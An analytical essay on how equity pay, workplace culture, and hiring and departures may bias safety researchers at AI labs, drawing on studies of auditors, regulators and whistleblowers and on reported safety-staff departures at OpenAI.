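Even an employee who sees the danger clearly may say nothing. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this kind of silence at companies accused of misstating their finances. They analysed 784 shareholder class actions, according to Posner (2016), writing for the law firm Cooley. Fortune (2017) reports that the study covered 663 companies, all of which faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011.

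Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so an employee with options loses money if the truth comes out. Call and colleagues found that companies gave ordinary employees more options while misreporting than in other years, and more than comparable companies gave. According to the trade magazine CFO, these grants averaged 2.49% of all shares at the misreporting companies and 1.62% at the comparison companies. Fortune reports a gap of only 14%, so the size of the difference depends a good deal on how one measures it. Grants fell 32% once the misreporting stopped.

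The comparison closest to Ruth's situation is among the misreporting companies. Those where no employee blew the whistle had granted options worth 2.44% of their shares during the violation, compared with 1.37% at those where one did. Call and colleagues argue that managers had a reason to use options to discourage whistleblowing, and that companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing.

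Companies did not grant the options at random, though, so a gap like this can arise even if options have no effect on anyone's willingness to speak. In a hypothetical example, 100 young companies grant many options and 100 old ones grant few. Employees at the young companies blow the whistle less often for an unrelated reason, perhaps because only a few people there see the accounts.

| | Options granted | Whistleblower | No whistleblower |
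|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 young companies | 3% of shares | 10 | 90 |
| 100 old companies | 1% of shares | 30 | 70 |
| Average grant in each column | | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The companies without a whistleblower granted about 40% more options on average, even though the options didn't stop anyone from blowing the whistle. Researchers can adjust for a company's age, but not for everything that might matter.

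Other explanations are possible. A company in trouble may pay people in options because it is short of cash, and also hide its problems from investors. Employees who like their employer may both accept more of their pay in options and be slower to report its misconduct. The data also cover only companies that were sued, so they leave out any misreporting that stayed hidden, including cases where employees' silence kept it hidden.

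In a published discussion of the study, the accounting scholar Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and asked for more research into employees' motives. That assessment seems right. The pattern is what we would expect if options discourage employees from reporting fraud, and it should make a lab's board uneasy about large equity grants to the people who are supposed to report problems. But we can't tell from it how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet because of their options.

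Misreporting is also usually illegal, and an employee who discovers it may be sure that something is wrong. Ruth, however, has three doubtful test runs and no clear violation to report. She might find it easier to stay silent, since she could tell herself there was nothing to say.

### When stock favours caution

A shareholder also loses money when a company ignores a danger that later destroys it. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* applies this reasoning to fraud, arguing that executives with stock should be more willing to report abuses because long-term value depends partly on stopping them before they get out of control. But it notes that the evidence often contradicts this. It cites the study by Call and colleagues, as well as Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing.

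The Israeli experiment gives the argument some support. The voters who received assets moved towards the side that promised less conflict, and conflict seriously threatens the value of Israeli and Palestinian assets. Owning assets that a war could destroy may have made them think harder about war. But a war would damage most companies in a region, while a lab's stock reflects only harm to the lab.

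The timing of a harm matters as much as its size. In the earlier example, an objection lowers the share price by 10% and prevents an accident that would halve it, so Ruth gains by objecting if the chance of the accident is above 20%. But if she expects to sell four-fifths of her shares before any accident could happen, the accident would halve only the remaining fifth, a loss of a tenth of her wealth in stock. Objecting would still cost her a tenth, so she would break even only if the accident were certain.

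It also matters whether staff hold shares or options. Suppose a risky launch is equally likely to raise the share price from $83 to $123 or cut it to $43. On average, someone who owns a share gains nothing. But a recruit with an option to buy at $83 gains $40 if the launch goes well and loses nothing if it goes badly, so the recruit has a financial reason to want the launch. Someone with an Anthropic option to buy at $2.91 does not, because that option gains and loses value much as a share does.

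Stock therefore gives employees a financial reason to be cautious when the company would bear much of the harm, the harm would come before they can sell, and they hold shares or options that behave like shares. A model that might leak customers' data next month fits these conditions fairly well, but one that might help someone build a weapon in three years fits them badly.

Even when caution would protect the value of an employee's stock, owning it gives her a reason to be cautious only if she believes the danger is real. If she has persuaded herself that the test results are noise, she sees a delay only as a loss. Reporting fraud lowers the share price at once, while the benefit of stopping it early comes later and is hard to see.

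### From a few dollars to millions

Most of the experiments involved stakes of a few dollars, while Ruth has $8.3 million at stake. No study described here shows how the bias grows with the amount of money, or whether it levels off. Larger stakes might instead make people more careful, because they know others will suspect them. The effect of taking a side did not depend on payment among advisers, so this finding is the most likely to carry over to a lab, though it is unknown how much Ruth's stock adds to the effect.

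Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman argue that incentives influence judgment more when they are immediate, compelling and clear than when they are remote and uncertain. This is one reason to expect stock to matter. An employee of a listed lab can check the share price every day, while any harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers and may never happen.

Safety staff may be harder to sway than auditors and students, because many took the job out of worry about AI and some would be ashamed to find that money had influenced them. But auditors are also supposed to be sceptical, and they still leaned towards whoever had hired them. Concern about AI could make Ruth look harder for danger without making her better at noticing when she has explained it away.

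Without holding a lottery, a lab could remove the names from a set of ambiguous test results, tell some evaluators that the results came from the lab's own model and others that they came from a rival's, and compare the ratings. A gap would show the combined effect of loyalty and financial interest. To separate the two, the lab would need to compare people with different amounts of stock, who would probably differ in other ways.

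The optimism in Google's betting markets had faded by the end of the period Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. Experienced employees bet against it and won, and those who kept losing tended to stop playing. Employees could improve because a quarter was usually long enough to find out whether a project had shipped. But if Ruth dismisses her three runs and nothing terrible happens, she won't know whether she was right about the model or nobody had tried to misuse it yet.

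## How do colleagues and daily work change a safety researcher's outlook?

Alarming test results worry Ruth less than they did three years ago. She may have learned that they usually have dull explanations, or she may have absorbed the outlook of the people she works with, nearly all of whom want the launch to go ahead. Much of the theory of cognitive capture comes from economists and lawyers who tried to answer a similar question about bank regulators after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

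### Capture without bribes

In 2008, the economist Willem Buiter attributed the US Federal Reserve's response to the growing financial panic to "cognitive regulatory capture". He argued that officials had absorbed the aims and worldview of the industry they oversaw "as if by osmosis" (quoted in Kwak 2014, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*).

That diagnosis is hard to prove. A central bank that cuts interest rates when share prices fall may have adopted shareholders' worries, or it may have judged correctly that the fall will hurt everyone else. The word "osmosis" also doesn't explain how an outlook spreads from one group of people to another.

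Kwak, a law professor, calls this process cultural capture. He suggests that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. He expects these influences to matter most when the issues are technically complex and the industry has high status, a social purpose regulators can share, and many personal ties to people like them.

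A leading AI lab fits that description at least as well as a bank does. Safety staff often have the same training as the researchers who build the models, and many joined because they believe in the company's stated purpose. They also have the same employer as the people they check, which makes them closer to those people than a bank regulator is to bankers.

### Identifying with the company

People favour their own group even when it was formed arbitrarily. Kwak describes experiments in which participants, grouped by a trivial feature, gave more money to members of their own group and trusted them more. Trainee officers in the Swiss army did the same with members of their own platoons, to which the army had assigned them at random.

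He also tells a story from 2010, when staff from a new US consumer protection agency visited a large bank. A bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

In a lab, this might start with Ruth saying "we" when she talks about the company. Then a journalist criticises a launch, and she feels accused. Later, an engineer tells her that a faulty grading script explains her worrying results, and she accepts this after five minutes, without asking for the logs as she would have if the engineer worked for a rival company.

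Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, looked for this kind of attachment in an anonymous survey of 254 supervisors at the two Dutch agencies that oversee the financial sector. They asked, for example, whether the supervisors took criticism of the sector as a personal insult and whether they said "we" rather than "they" about it. The average score was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so strong attachment was not typical.

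Supervisors who had worked in finance for longer identified more with the sector, and those who identified with it more reported performing their jobs less well. Other things being equal, each standard deviation of identification was associated with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in reported performance. The link almost vanished among supervisors strongly attached to their profession. Veltrop and de Haan's estimates imply a fall of about 0.37 for supervisors one standard deviation below average in professional attachment, and only 0.03 for those one standard deviation above.

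These numbers are weak evidence. Supervisors rated their own performance, as they thought their boss would, on items such as whether they completed their assigned duties. Someone who is too lenient with banks might still complete every duty. The raw correlation between identification and performance was also close to zero (-0.05). The negative link appeared only after Veltrop and de Haan adjusted for other factors, including how strongly people identified with their profession and their agency. That adjustment is defensible, because some people get attached to everything.

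The more important question for a theory of gradual capture is whether supervisors grow closer to an industry the longer they oversee it. Veltrop and de Haan conclude that they do not, but their regression shows a small positive link between years as a supervisor and identification with the sector (0.14, significant at the 5% level). Because they surveyed people only once, that link could arise because supervisors who dislike the industry leave sooner.

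Auditors show a similar pattern. Bamber and Iyer (2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors for *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to give way to the client's preferred position. *Auditors' identification with their clients* (Svanberg and Öhman, 2015) reports evidence of the same link among 141 Swedish auditors outside the four largest firms. These surveys can't rule out the reverse explanation, that auditors who tend to give way get on better with their clients and so come to identify with them.

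In Bamber and Iyer's survey, auditors who had more experience or identified more with their profession gave in to clients less. This is mildly encouraging for senior safety staff, but experience made no difference in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's auditing experiment, whose participants were mostly young.

Unlike any of these professionals, Ruth works for the organisation she is supposed to check, so loyalty to her employer works against her independence. A Dutch supervisor can be loyal to the agency instead of the banks, and supervisors who identified more with their agency reported better performance.

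Ruth could be loyal to her profession instead. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which people often cite as an agency that industry has not captured. Its staff tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment, and they expect the same of one another. Many safety researchers likewise arrive with strong views about the dangers of AI. But Bauer's *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* draws on social identity theory to argue that a professional identity protects auditors only when they have it in mind. Auditors belong to a profession with exams, licences and a disciplinary body. AI safety has nothing comparable, so Ruth has fewer reminders of her professional identity.

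### Deferring to impressive people

Deferring to experts is often sensible, but people also defer to status that is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment that Kwak describes, participants in a bargaining game offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, even though the experimenters had in effect assigned the label at random.

Before the financial crisis, regulators who could not follow the mathematics of the new risk models had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a new theory backed by famous economists. Their support was some evidence for the theory, but Kwak argues that agreeing with it also made a regulator look sophisticated.

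Ruth faces a similar temptation when one of the lab's best-known researchers glances at her three runs and calls them an artefact of the test setup. He built much of the model and has been right about its abilities many times, but being good at building models doesn't make him a good judge of whether a stranger could use one to make a weapon. She can't fully check his explanation before the launch. She will look like she understands models if she agrees, but not if she objects and turns out to be wrong. She repeats his phrase at the next meeting, and two colleagues who were also unsure now have her word for it as well as his.

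Trust in leaders can have a similar effect. In a survey of 198 auditors in Sweden, those who saw a client's leadership as "transformational" (roughly, inspiring) were less objective about that client (Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer, 2017). Identification with the client explained only part of the effect, so a leader may sway even auditors who don't feel like part of the team. This was again a survey, so the auditors' liking for a client could have influenced how they saw its leaders.

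This result is awkward for labs whose executives talk openly about the dangers of AI. If Ruth believes her chief executive is as worried as she is, she has some reason to think he will weigh her findings fairly. But she also has less reason to press an uncertain finding, because she can assume he would have stopped the launch if it were serious. He, in turn, may assume she would have raised it more forcefully if it were serious.

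### Keeping the peace

People care what others think of them, especially others they will see again. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers whose pace depended on how productive the cashiers directly behind them were. The effect disappeared among cashiers whose shifts rarely overlapped, which suggests that they cared about the opinions of coworkers who could watch them and whom they would see again.

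Even one meeting can change a person's outlook. In 2009, US Treasury officials invited a group of bloggers to a discussion. The only material benefit to the bloggers was cookies, but one of them, Steve Randy Waldman, wrote that he left with more sympathy for the officials than he came with. He concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little".

Safety researchers also have more contact with the colleagues a delay would inconvenience than with the people it might protect. Kwak describes a similar imbalance among regulators, quoting the head of the US derivatives regulator, who said in early 2011 that probably more than 90% of the agency's 475 recent meetings on new rules had been with large institutions or corporations. Consumers also had an interest in the rules but were largely absent from the meetings. When Ruth thinks about delaying a launch, she can picture the engineer who will have to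 cancel a holiday, but she knows the possible victims of a biological attack only as a number in a spreadsheet.

At first this pressure may affect only what Ruth writes, but it can later change what she believes. Kwak draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done. A regulator who thinks banks harm ordinary people will feel uncomfortable siding with the banks, and can remove the discomfort by coming to believe that free markets help ordinary people. Once Ruth has softened two reports to avoid a quarrel, she has a motive to believe the softer wording was more accurate.

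The best-known account of capture from inside a regulator comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the finance professor David Beim reviewed the lessons of the financial crisis in 2009. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), his report said a number of people thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and so had been less aggressive in finding and following up problems. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused.

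Beim collected people's opinions of a failure afterwards, and deference can mean that supervisors saw problems but kept quiet. Three weeks is too short for the slow change of worldview that cognitive capture theory usually describes. A newcomer may pick up within days how hard colleagues push and whom they avoid annoying, and only later come to believe that this is the right way to do the job.

### Arguing a side

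The surveys of supervisors and auditors can't show whether the attachment or the lenient judgment came first. Debating competitions avoid that problem because the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) asked experienced debaters at international competitions about facts relevant to the motion and about their confidence in their side. The debaters' answers shifted towards the side they had been assigned.

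Debaters learned their side only shortly before the debate, but they had begun to persuade themselves of it before anyone spoke. An hour of hearing arguments from both sides did not remove the effect, nor did a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers. An earlier draft by Schwardmann and colleagues also reports shifts in the debaters' attitudes. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but the debaters were skilled and knew that their side had been assigned at random.

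This adds to the earlier experiments by suggesting that taking a side can influence even people with practice at seeing both sides of a question, and that listening to an opponent for an hour isn't enough to undo that influence.

Taking a side can also work against the company. If the lab asks Ruth to find everything that could go wrong with a model, she will be arguing that it is dangerous and may come to overestimate the danger. If the lab asks her to write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, she will be arguing for the launch. She could sincerely reach different conclusions from the same three runs, depending on which document she had to write. A debate is over within hours, but Ruth may write safety cases for years, and nobody has measured whether the effect builds up with repetition or wears off between documents.

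### Small steps

These influences can shift Ruth's outlook without a distinct moment when she changes her mind. New employees tend to learn a lab's vocabulary before they learn its arguments. Ruth used to write that a model might help someone kill people. Now, like her colleagues, she writes that it provides "uplift" and that the "residual risk" is acceptable, because the terms are precise and everyone understands them. The terms also make the danger easier to accept. Kwak cites the law professor Lawrence Baxter, who argues that the shared background and experience of the most powerful players shape the language of financial regulation.

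Inside information changes how Ruth listens to outsiders. A critic writes that the lab ignored a danger, but she knows that a team spent two months on it. After this happens a few times, she stops reading critics closely and misses the one who is right. Knowing secrets is also pleasant. One Anthropic employee listed the appeal of having inside information among the biases they thought they had, along with having a stable, high-status job and not wanting to hurt people's feelings.

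The belief that a worse company would win if this one slowed down may matter most, because it affects every decision about delay. Suppose Ruth thinks that launching now carries a 2% risk of serious harm, and that the six-week trial with volunteers would halve it. The trial would then cut the risk by one percentage point. She also thinks a six-week delay would raise by 3 percentage points the chance that a less careful rival takes the lead, and that a rival's lead would add a 10% risk of serious harm. The delay would therefore add 0.3 points of risk, which is less than the trial would remove, so she recommends the trial.

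Three years of conversations about rivals could change those last two numbers. If she now thinks that the delay would raise the rival's chances by 8 points and that the rival's lead would add a 20% risk, the delay adds 1.6 points of risk, and she recommends launching. Her reading of the three runs hasn't changed. She can't test at the lab whether 3 or 8 is closer to the truth, so she is likely to rely on what people around her think.

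The argument that someone else might build dangerous AI anyway could be correct, but it also resolves a tension for anyone who fears AI and is paid to help build it. Before joining Anthropic in late 2025, one researcher wrote that this argument was the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An employee who holds that view and stops believing in the dangerous rival loses the main justification for the company's work.

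### What insiders may have learned

Insiders may also change their minds for good reasons. Ruth has seen how often a frightening result turns out to come from a fault in the test. She knows which safeguards held up when colleagues attacked them, and which managers stopped a launch when nobody outside the company was watching. An outsider who has seen none of this should expect to disagree with her.

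Kwak accepts that officials may have been genuinely persuaded that free financial markets were good for the public, and that a bad outcome doesn't prove the decision behind it was bad. He also thinks it will usually be impossible to prove that capture decided a policy, because the influences he describes make people more willing to accept ideas that already have plausible arguments behind them. Closeness has benefits too, since regulators often learn more from firms they get on with. Similarly, an evaluator the engineers distrusted would find out about fewer problems.

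The researcher who joined Anthropic in 2025 expected the company to be something of an echo chamber and thought that people generally absorb the views of those around them. The researcher planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, and had already published their main views about AI risk. But they declined to promise never to move closer to their colleagues' opinions, because they had no strong reason to distrust their later conclusions in advance.

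It seems reasonable for evidence from inside a lab to reassure a safety researcher, since an evaluator whom no such evidence could reassure would be of little use. But a researcher whom the lab had captured would also feel that they had simply learned more, so that feeling can't show whether the reassurance is justified.

### Telling learning from capture

One test for bias is whether a researcher's views move only in the convenient direction. Someone who weighs evidence properly can't expect it to reassure them on average. Suppose Ruth joins a lab thinking there is a 20% chance that its safeguards will fail badly. If there is a two-thirds chance that inside evidence will lower her estimate to 10%, there must be a one-third chance that the evidence will raise her estimate to 40%, so that the average stays at 20%. If she expected reassurance whatever she found, she should have lowered her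 estimate before she started.

It would therefore be suspicious if recruits almost always became less worried, although recruits at one lab see much the same evidence. If the safeguards are better than outsiders think, thirty new employees could all be right to worry less.

We could learn more from Ruth's opinions on many separate questions. Suppose she has changed her mind 20 times in three years, about whether a test was too easy, a safeguard was strong or a rival was reckless. If learning were equally likely to push her either way, the chance of 18 or more changes favouring launch would be about one in 5,000. The real odds would be less extreme, because her changes of mind are partly linked, since coming to trust one team might alter several opinions at once, and because newcomers may be predictably too worried about some things. Still, 18 out of 20 would need an explanation.

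Comparing labs avoids some of these problems. If safety staff at three labs each come to believe their own lab is the most careful, at least two of the groups must be wrong, however much inside information they have.

It also helps to ask what changed someone's mind. "The safeguard blocked 97 of 100 attacks" is a reason others can check. "I've seen how seriously people here take this" may be true, but a captured employee would probably say it too. If the evidence is confidential, Ruth could still describe it to an outside evaluator with access. The test isn't perfect, because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards and some expertise is hard to put into words. She would do better to write down, on joining, what would make her more or less worried. The researcher who published their views before joining Anthropic left a partial record to compare with their later views. They put the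 chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no company had an adequate plan.

A lab could test whether information or company life changed Ruth's outlook by giving the files that reassured her to an evaluator who has never worked there. If the evaluator is reassured too, the evidence probably explains the change. If the evaluator is still alarmed, either company life has swayed Ruth's judgment or the files leave out something she knows. The evaluator should preferably read the files outside the lab's office, because spending six months there would expose the evaluator to company life as well.

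Comparing forecasts can show whether insiders' knowledge makes them more accurate. Ruth and a group of outsiders could each predict whether testers will break a new safeguard within a month of its release, or whether a rival will match the model within half a year. If Ruth's predictions improve over time and beat the outsiders', she has learned something about those subjects. If testers keep breaking safeguards she expected to hold, she is overconfident. Even accurate predictions of this kind wouldn't prove that she can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

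How a group treats a well-informed dissenter is also revealing, though easier to judge in hindsight. In 2005 the finance scholar Raghuram Rajan argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global financial system less stable. Kwak recounts that a vice chair of the Federal Reserve and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and that policy did not change. His critics may have had respectable reasons at the time. To judge a lab, one can ask whether its staff can explain what is wrong with a dissenter's argument or can only criticise the person making it.

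### Critics have friends too

People outside the labs who think AI will probably end in disaster also tend to live and work among people who agree with them. All three of Kwak's routes apply to them. They may see themselves as the few who take the danger seriously, defer to admired writers who warned about it early, and risk losing friends if they become more hopeful. Although they chose their side, campaigners whose job is to argue for a pause in AI development are in much the same position as debaters assigned one side of a motion.

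The same tests apply to critics. Someone who dismisses every new safeguard as a publicity stunt and treats every incident as proof of doom is also changing their views in only one direction. Critics can say what evidence would reassure them and make forecasts that could prove wrong. Unlike insiders, they may not have access to the evidence most likely to change their minds, because it may be confidential to a company.

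The fact that both sides are biased doesn't mean the truth is halfway between them, and their errors have different consequences. Ruth helps decide whether a particular model is released next week, while most critics can only try to persuade the people who make that decision. Some people hold lab employees to a higher standard for this reason, and because their employer is building the technology that might cause the disaster, even though they accept that pessimists are biased too. An exaggerated warning can also do harm, by delaying a useful medicine or making people ignore the next warning, but a critic has to convince several other people before a mistaken warning changes a launch.

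Insiders and critics also argue about whether friends and colleagues distort a person's judgment more than equity does. The Anthropic employee who listed their own biases attributed only a tiny fraction of their total bias to equity. No experiment has compared the influence of friends with that of equity worth several million dollars.

The effects of stock pay and of colleagues are also hard to separate in a lab, because the colleagues own stock too. If Ruth gave up all her shares, she would still eat lunch with people who hold millions of dollars' worth. If their equity has made them more optimistic about the company, she could pick up that optimism from them.

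## How do hiring and departures affect disagreement inside a lab?

Even if Ruth's colleagues never influence her, her team's average opinion can shift because of who joins and who leaves. To an outsider, this selection effect looks much like cognitive capture.

### Joining, leaving and speaking up

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the standard account in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), the organisation picks the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). Schneider expected this to make staff more alike, and warned that an organisation full of similar people may not notice when it needs to change.

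In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested this with personality data on about 13,000 managers at 142 US organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled each other more than chance would explain. That fits the theory, but it can't show which of the three processes made them alike. The study also measured personality, which is very different from an opinion about whether a model is dangerous.

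In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave or they can stay and complain. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaint more of a chance to work. Hirschman worried that the members who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to go. For example, when the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people who would have pressed hardest for improvement.

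Those who stay may also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in the US government, where their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters. Their objections were predictable, which made them easy to discount. If Ruth objects to every launch, her managers may start to discount her objections too.

The labour economist Richard Freeman found in 1980 that unionised workers quit less than similar workers without a union, even after he accounted for differences in pay. Hirschman's theory predicts this if some workers who can complain do so instead of quitting. But a union also makes it harder to dismiss a member who complains, so the finding may not apply to a lab where someone could lose their job for objecting.

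### An invented team of 100

Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, of whom 30 doubt that its plans are safe. Each year 25% of these sceptics leave, compared with 10% of the others, and the lab hires nobody. After three years about 13 sceptics remain in a team of 64. Their share has fallen from 30% to 20% without anyone changing their mind.

If the lab picks five people at random to review a launch, the chance that none of them is a sceptic rises from 16% to 31%.

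Labs usually replace people who leave, so the result also depends on whom they hire. The table assumes that the lab fills every vacancy at the end of each year.

| Replacement hires | Staff after three years | Sceptics | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| 10% are sceptics | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| 30% are sceptics | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 52% are sceptics | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Hiring sceptics at their original share of 30% slows the decline, but if the lab kept doing so, their share of staff would still fall and eventually settle at about 15%. To keep the share at 30%, the lab would need slightly more than half of its recruits to be sceptics, because sceptics make up slightly more than half of the people who leave.

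The leaving rates are invented, and the example assumes that sceptics leave faster. To find out whether they do at a real lab, we would need to know how many safety staff have left and what they believed.

### The departures from OpenAI

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), Nolan reports that, according to several former employees, the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. We can't infer from the number of founders how many safety staff left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, or what share of the total they were.

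By one former employee's widely repeated estimate, OpenAI lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2024. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) attributes the estimate to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He said in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left.

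Goldman names ten people who left, including the two heads of the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. These departures account for most of the drop of 14, if Kokotajlo was counting the same people. But he had left the company and was a critic of it, and the article doesn't define who counted as AGI safety staff. OpenAI did not give its own figure. At least one later account changed "nearly half" to "more than half".

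A rough count suggests that these staff left unusually fast. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, which means about 18% left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, while Kokotajlo's group lost about 14 in roughly eight months. But people who work together don't decide independently, and the resignation of both team leaders in May probably prompted others to leave.

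Kokotajlo thought that the people leaving OpenAI were "individually giving up". He suspected that they shared his view that the company was not ready for the technology it was building, though he could not speak for all of them. If he was right about most of them, their departures are the clearest known case at a lab of the pattern Hirschman feared, in which the people most likely to push for change from inside leave instead.

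### When a lab closes a safety team

OpenAI has also closed several teams. It dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, and some of the members who stayed at the company moved to teams where they could do similar work. It closed the AGI readiness team that October, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist, and that Brundage did not say how the company was reassigning the team's other staff.

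In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up another team and transferred all seven of its employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said they had moved to similar work and called the change a routine reorganisation, according to Data Phoenix. The team's job had been to promote OpenAI's stated mission, so whether it was a safety team is debatable. Nobody left the company then, but the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, had left by August.

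In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Reporters compiled this list from prominent names, so it can't be used to calculate a departure rate, and it doesn't show that these people disagreed with the company. One of Axios' sources described the broader executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

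OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that merging safety into research in July would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics reply that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

Suppose a lab takes ten sceptics who work together and puts one in each of ten product teams. Each may hear about a problem months earlier, while it is still easy to fix. But each also has to raise it with colleagues who mostly disagree, without the other nine to check the reasoning or sign the objection. Scattering sceptics probably helps with ordinary faults, which product teams want to fix anyway. It seems more likely to hurt at a critical moment, when an objection needs support.

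### What the retention figures measure

SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures include every kind of employee and come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small.

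In a newer analysis, the data company Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, while DeepMind's was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

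These ratios depend on growth as well as on departures. A lab of 1,000 people that loses 50 has a ratio of 22 if it hires 1,100 and a ratio of 2 if it hires 100, although 5% of its staff left in both cases. Zeki also estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios imply that for every 100 people at the start of the year, about 7 left Anthropic and 21 left OpenAI. SignalFire's older figures imply about 11 a year at Anthropic and 18 at OpenAI.

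The two sources therefore roughly agree that people leave OpenAI faster. Another SignalFire report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams only two to three times faster than they were losing people. That is far below Zeki's ratio for Anthropic, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

None of these figures separates safety staff from everyone else, and Zeki leaves out managers and executives, including most heads of safety. A lab could keep 90% of its researchers each year while losing half of its sceptics. Kokotajlo's estimate has faults, but it is the only public figure for how fast safety staff left a lab.

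At a lab growing this quickly, hiring can change the mix of opinion more than departures do. Suppose the invented team of 100 grows by 152% in one year, nobody leaves, and 10% of the recruits are sceptics. The share of sceptics falls from 30% to 18%, a bigger drop than three years of departures caused. The number of sceptics rises from 30 to 45, but they are easier to outvote.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports, and it now has more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. SignalFire (2026) found that the leading labs now resemble large technology companies in their shares of sales, marketing and design staff. Those employees are part of the company whose outlook Ruth absorbs,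 even though they don't assess models.

### Hiring for the mission

A lab's reputation affects who applies. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic to do almost the same job. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, argued that a lab's safety record was becoming a way to attract researchers.

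Anthropic also screens for commitment through a culture interview that every candidate has with an employee. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the interview includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

The interview question about risking stock could help safety staff stay independent if it keeps out people who would never do so. But candidates who only want the money can guess the right answer and give it. The interview may also screen out useful dissent. Anthropic's mission, as most of its staff understand it, includes building very capable AI in order to influence how others build it. An applicant who would give up every share but thinks that plan is a mistake might fail the interview, or never apply. So a lab can select for people who care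 about safety and still end up with few who doubt its strategy.

### Waiting for the money

Stock also affects when people leave. An employee who has lost faith in the company will often wait to leave if a large grant is about to vest. In the invented team, suppose only 5% of the 30 sceptics leave in each of the three years before a listing, and half of those remaining leave in the year after it. About 13 are left, the same number as after three years of steady departures. The stock only delayed the loss, but retention would have looked excellent just before the listing.

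Hirschman's theory suggests that people who find it hard to leave will complain more, but this holds only if complaining is safe. Ruth would forfeit her unvested shares whether she quit or was dismissed for objecting, so she may stay and keep quiet. Low turnover therefore isn't good evidence that safety staff agree with the company.

A listing could change this once employees can sell. If Ruth sold her vested shares for about $4 million, losing the unvested half would still hurt, but she could live comfortably without the job. She could then object more forcefully, or decide she no longer needs to spend her days arguing with people who ignore her, and resign. A listing might therefore leave the lab with fewer people who object, though those who stay might do so more forcefully.

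It is too early to say which effect will be stronger at Anthropic. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing in November 2026, and many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring. Unvested stock gives employees a reason to stay, but the lock-up does not, because it also covers former employees.

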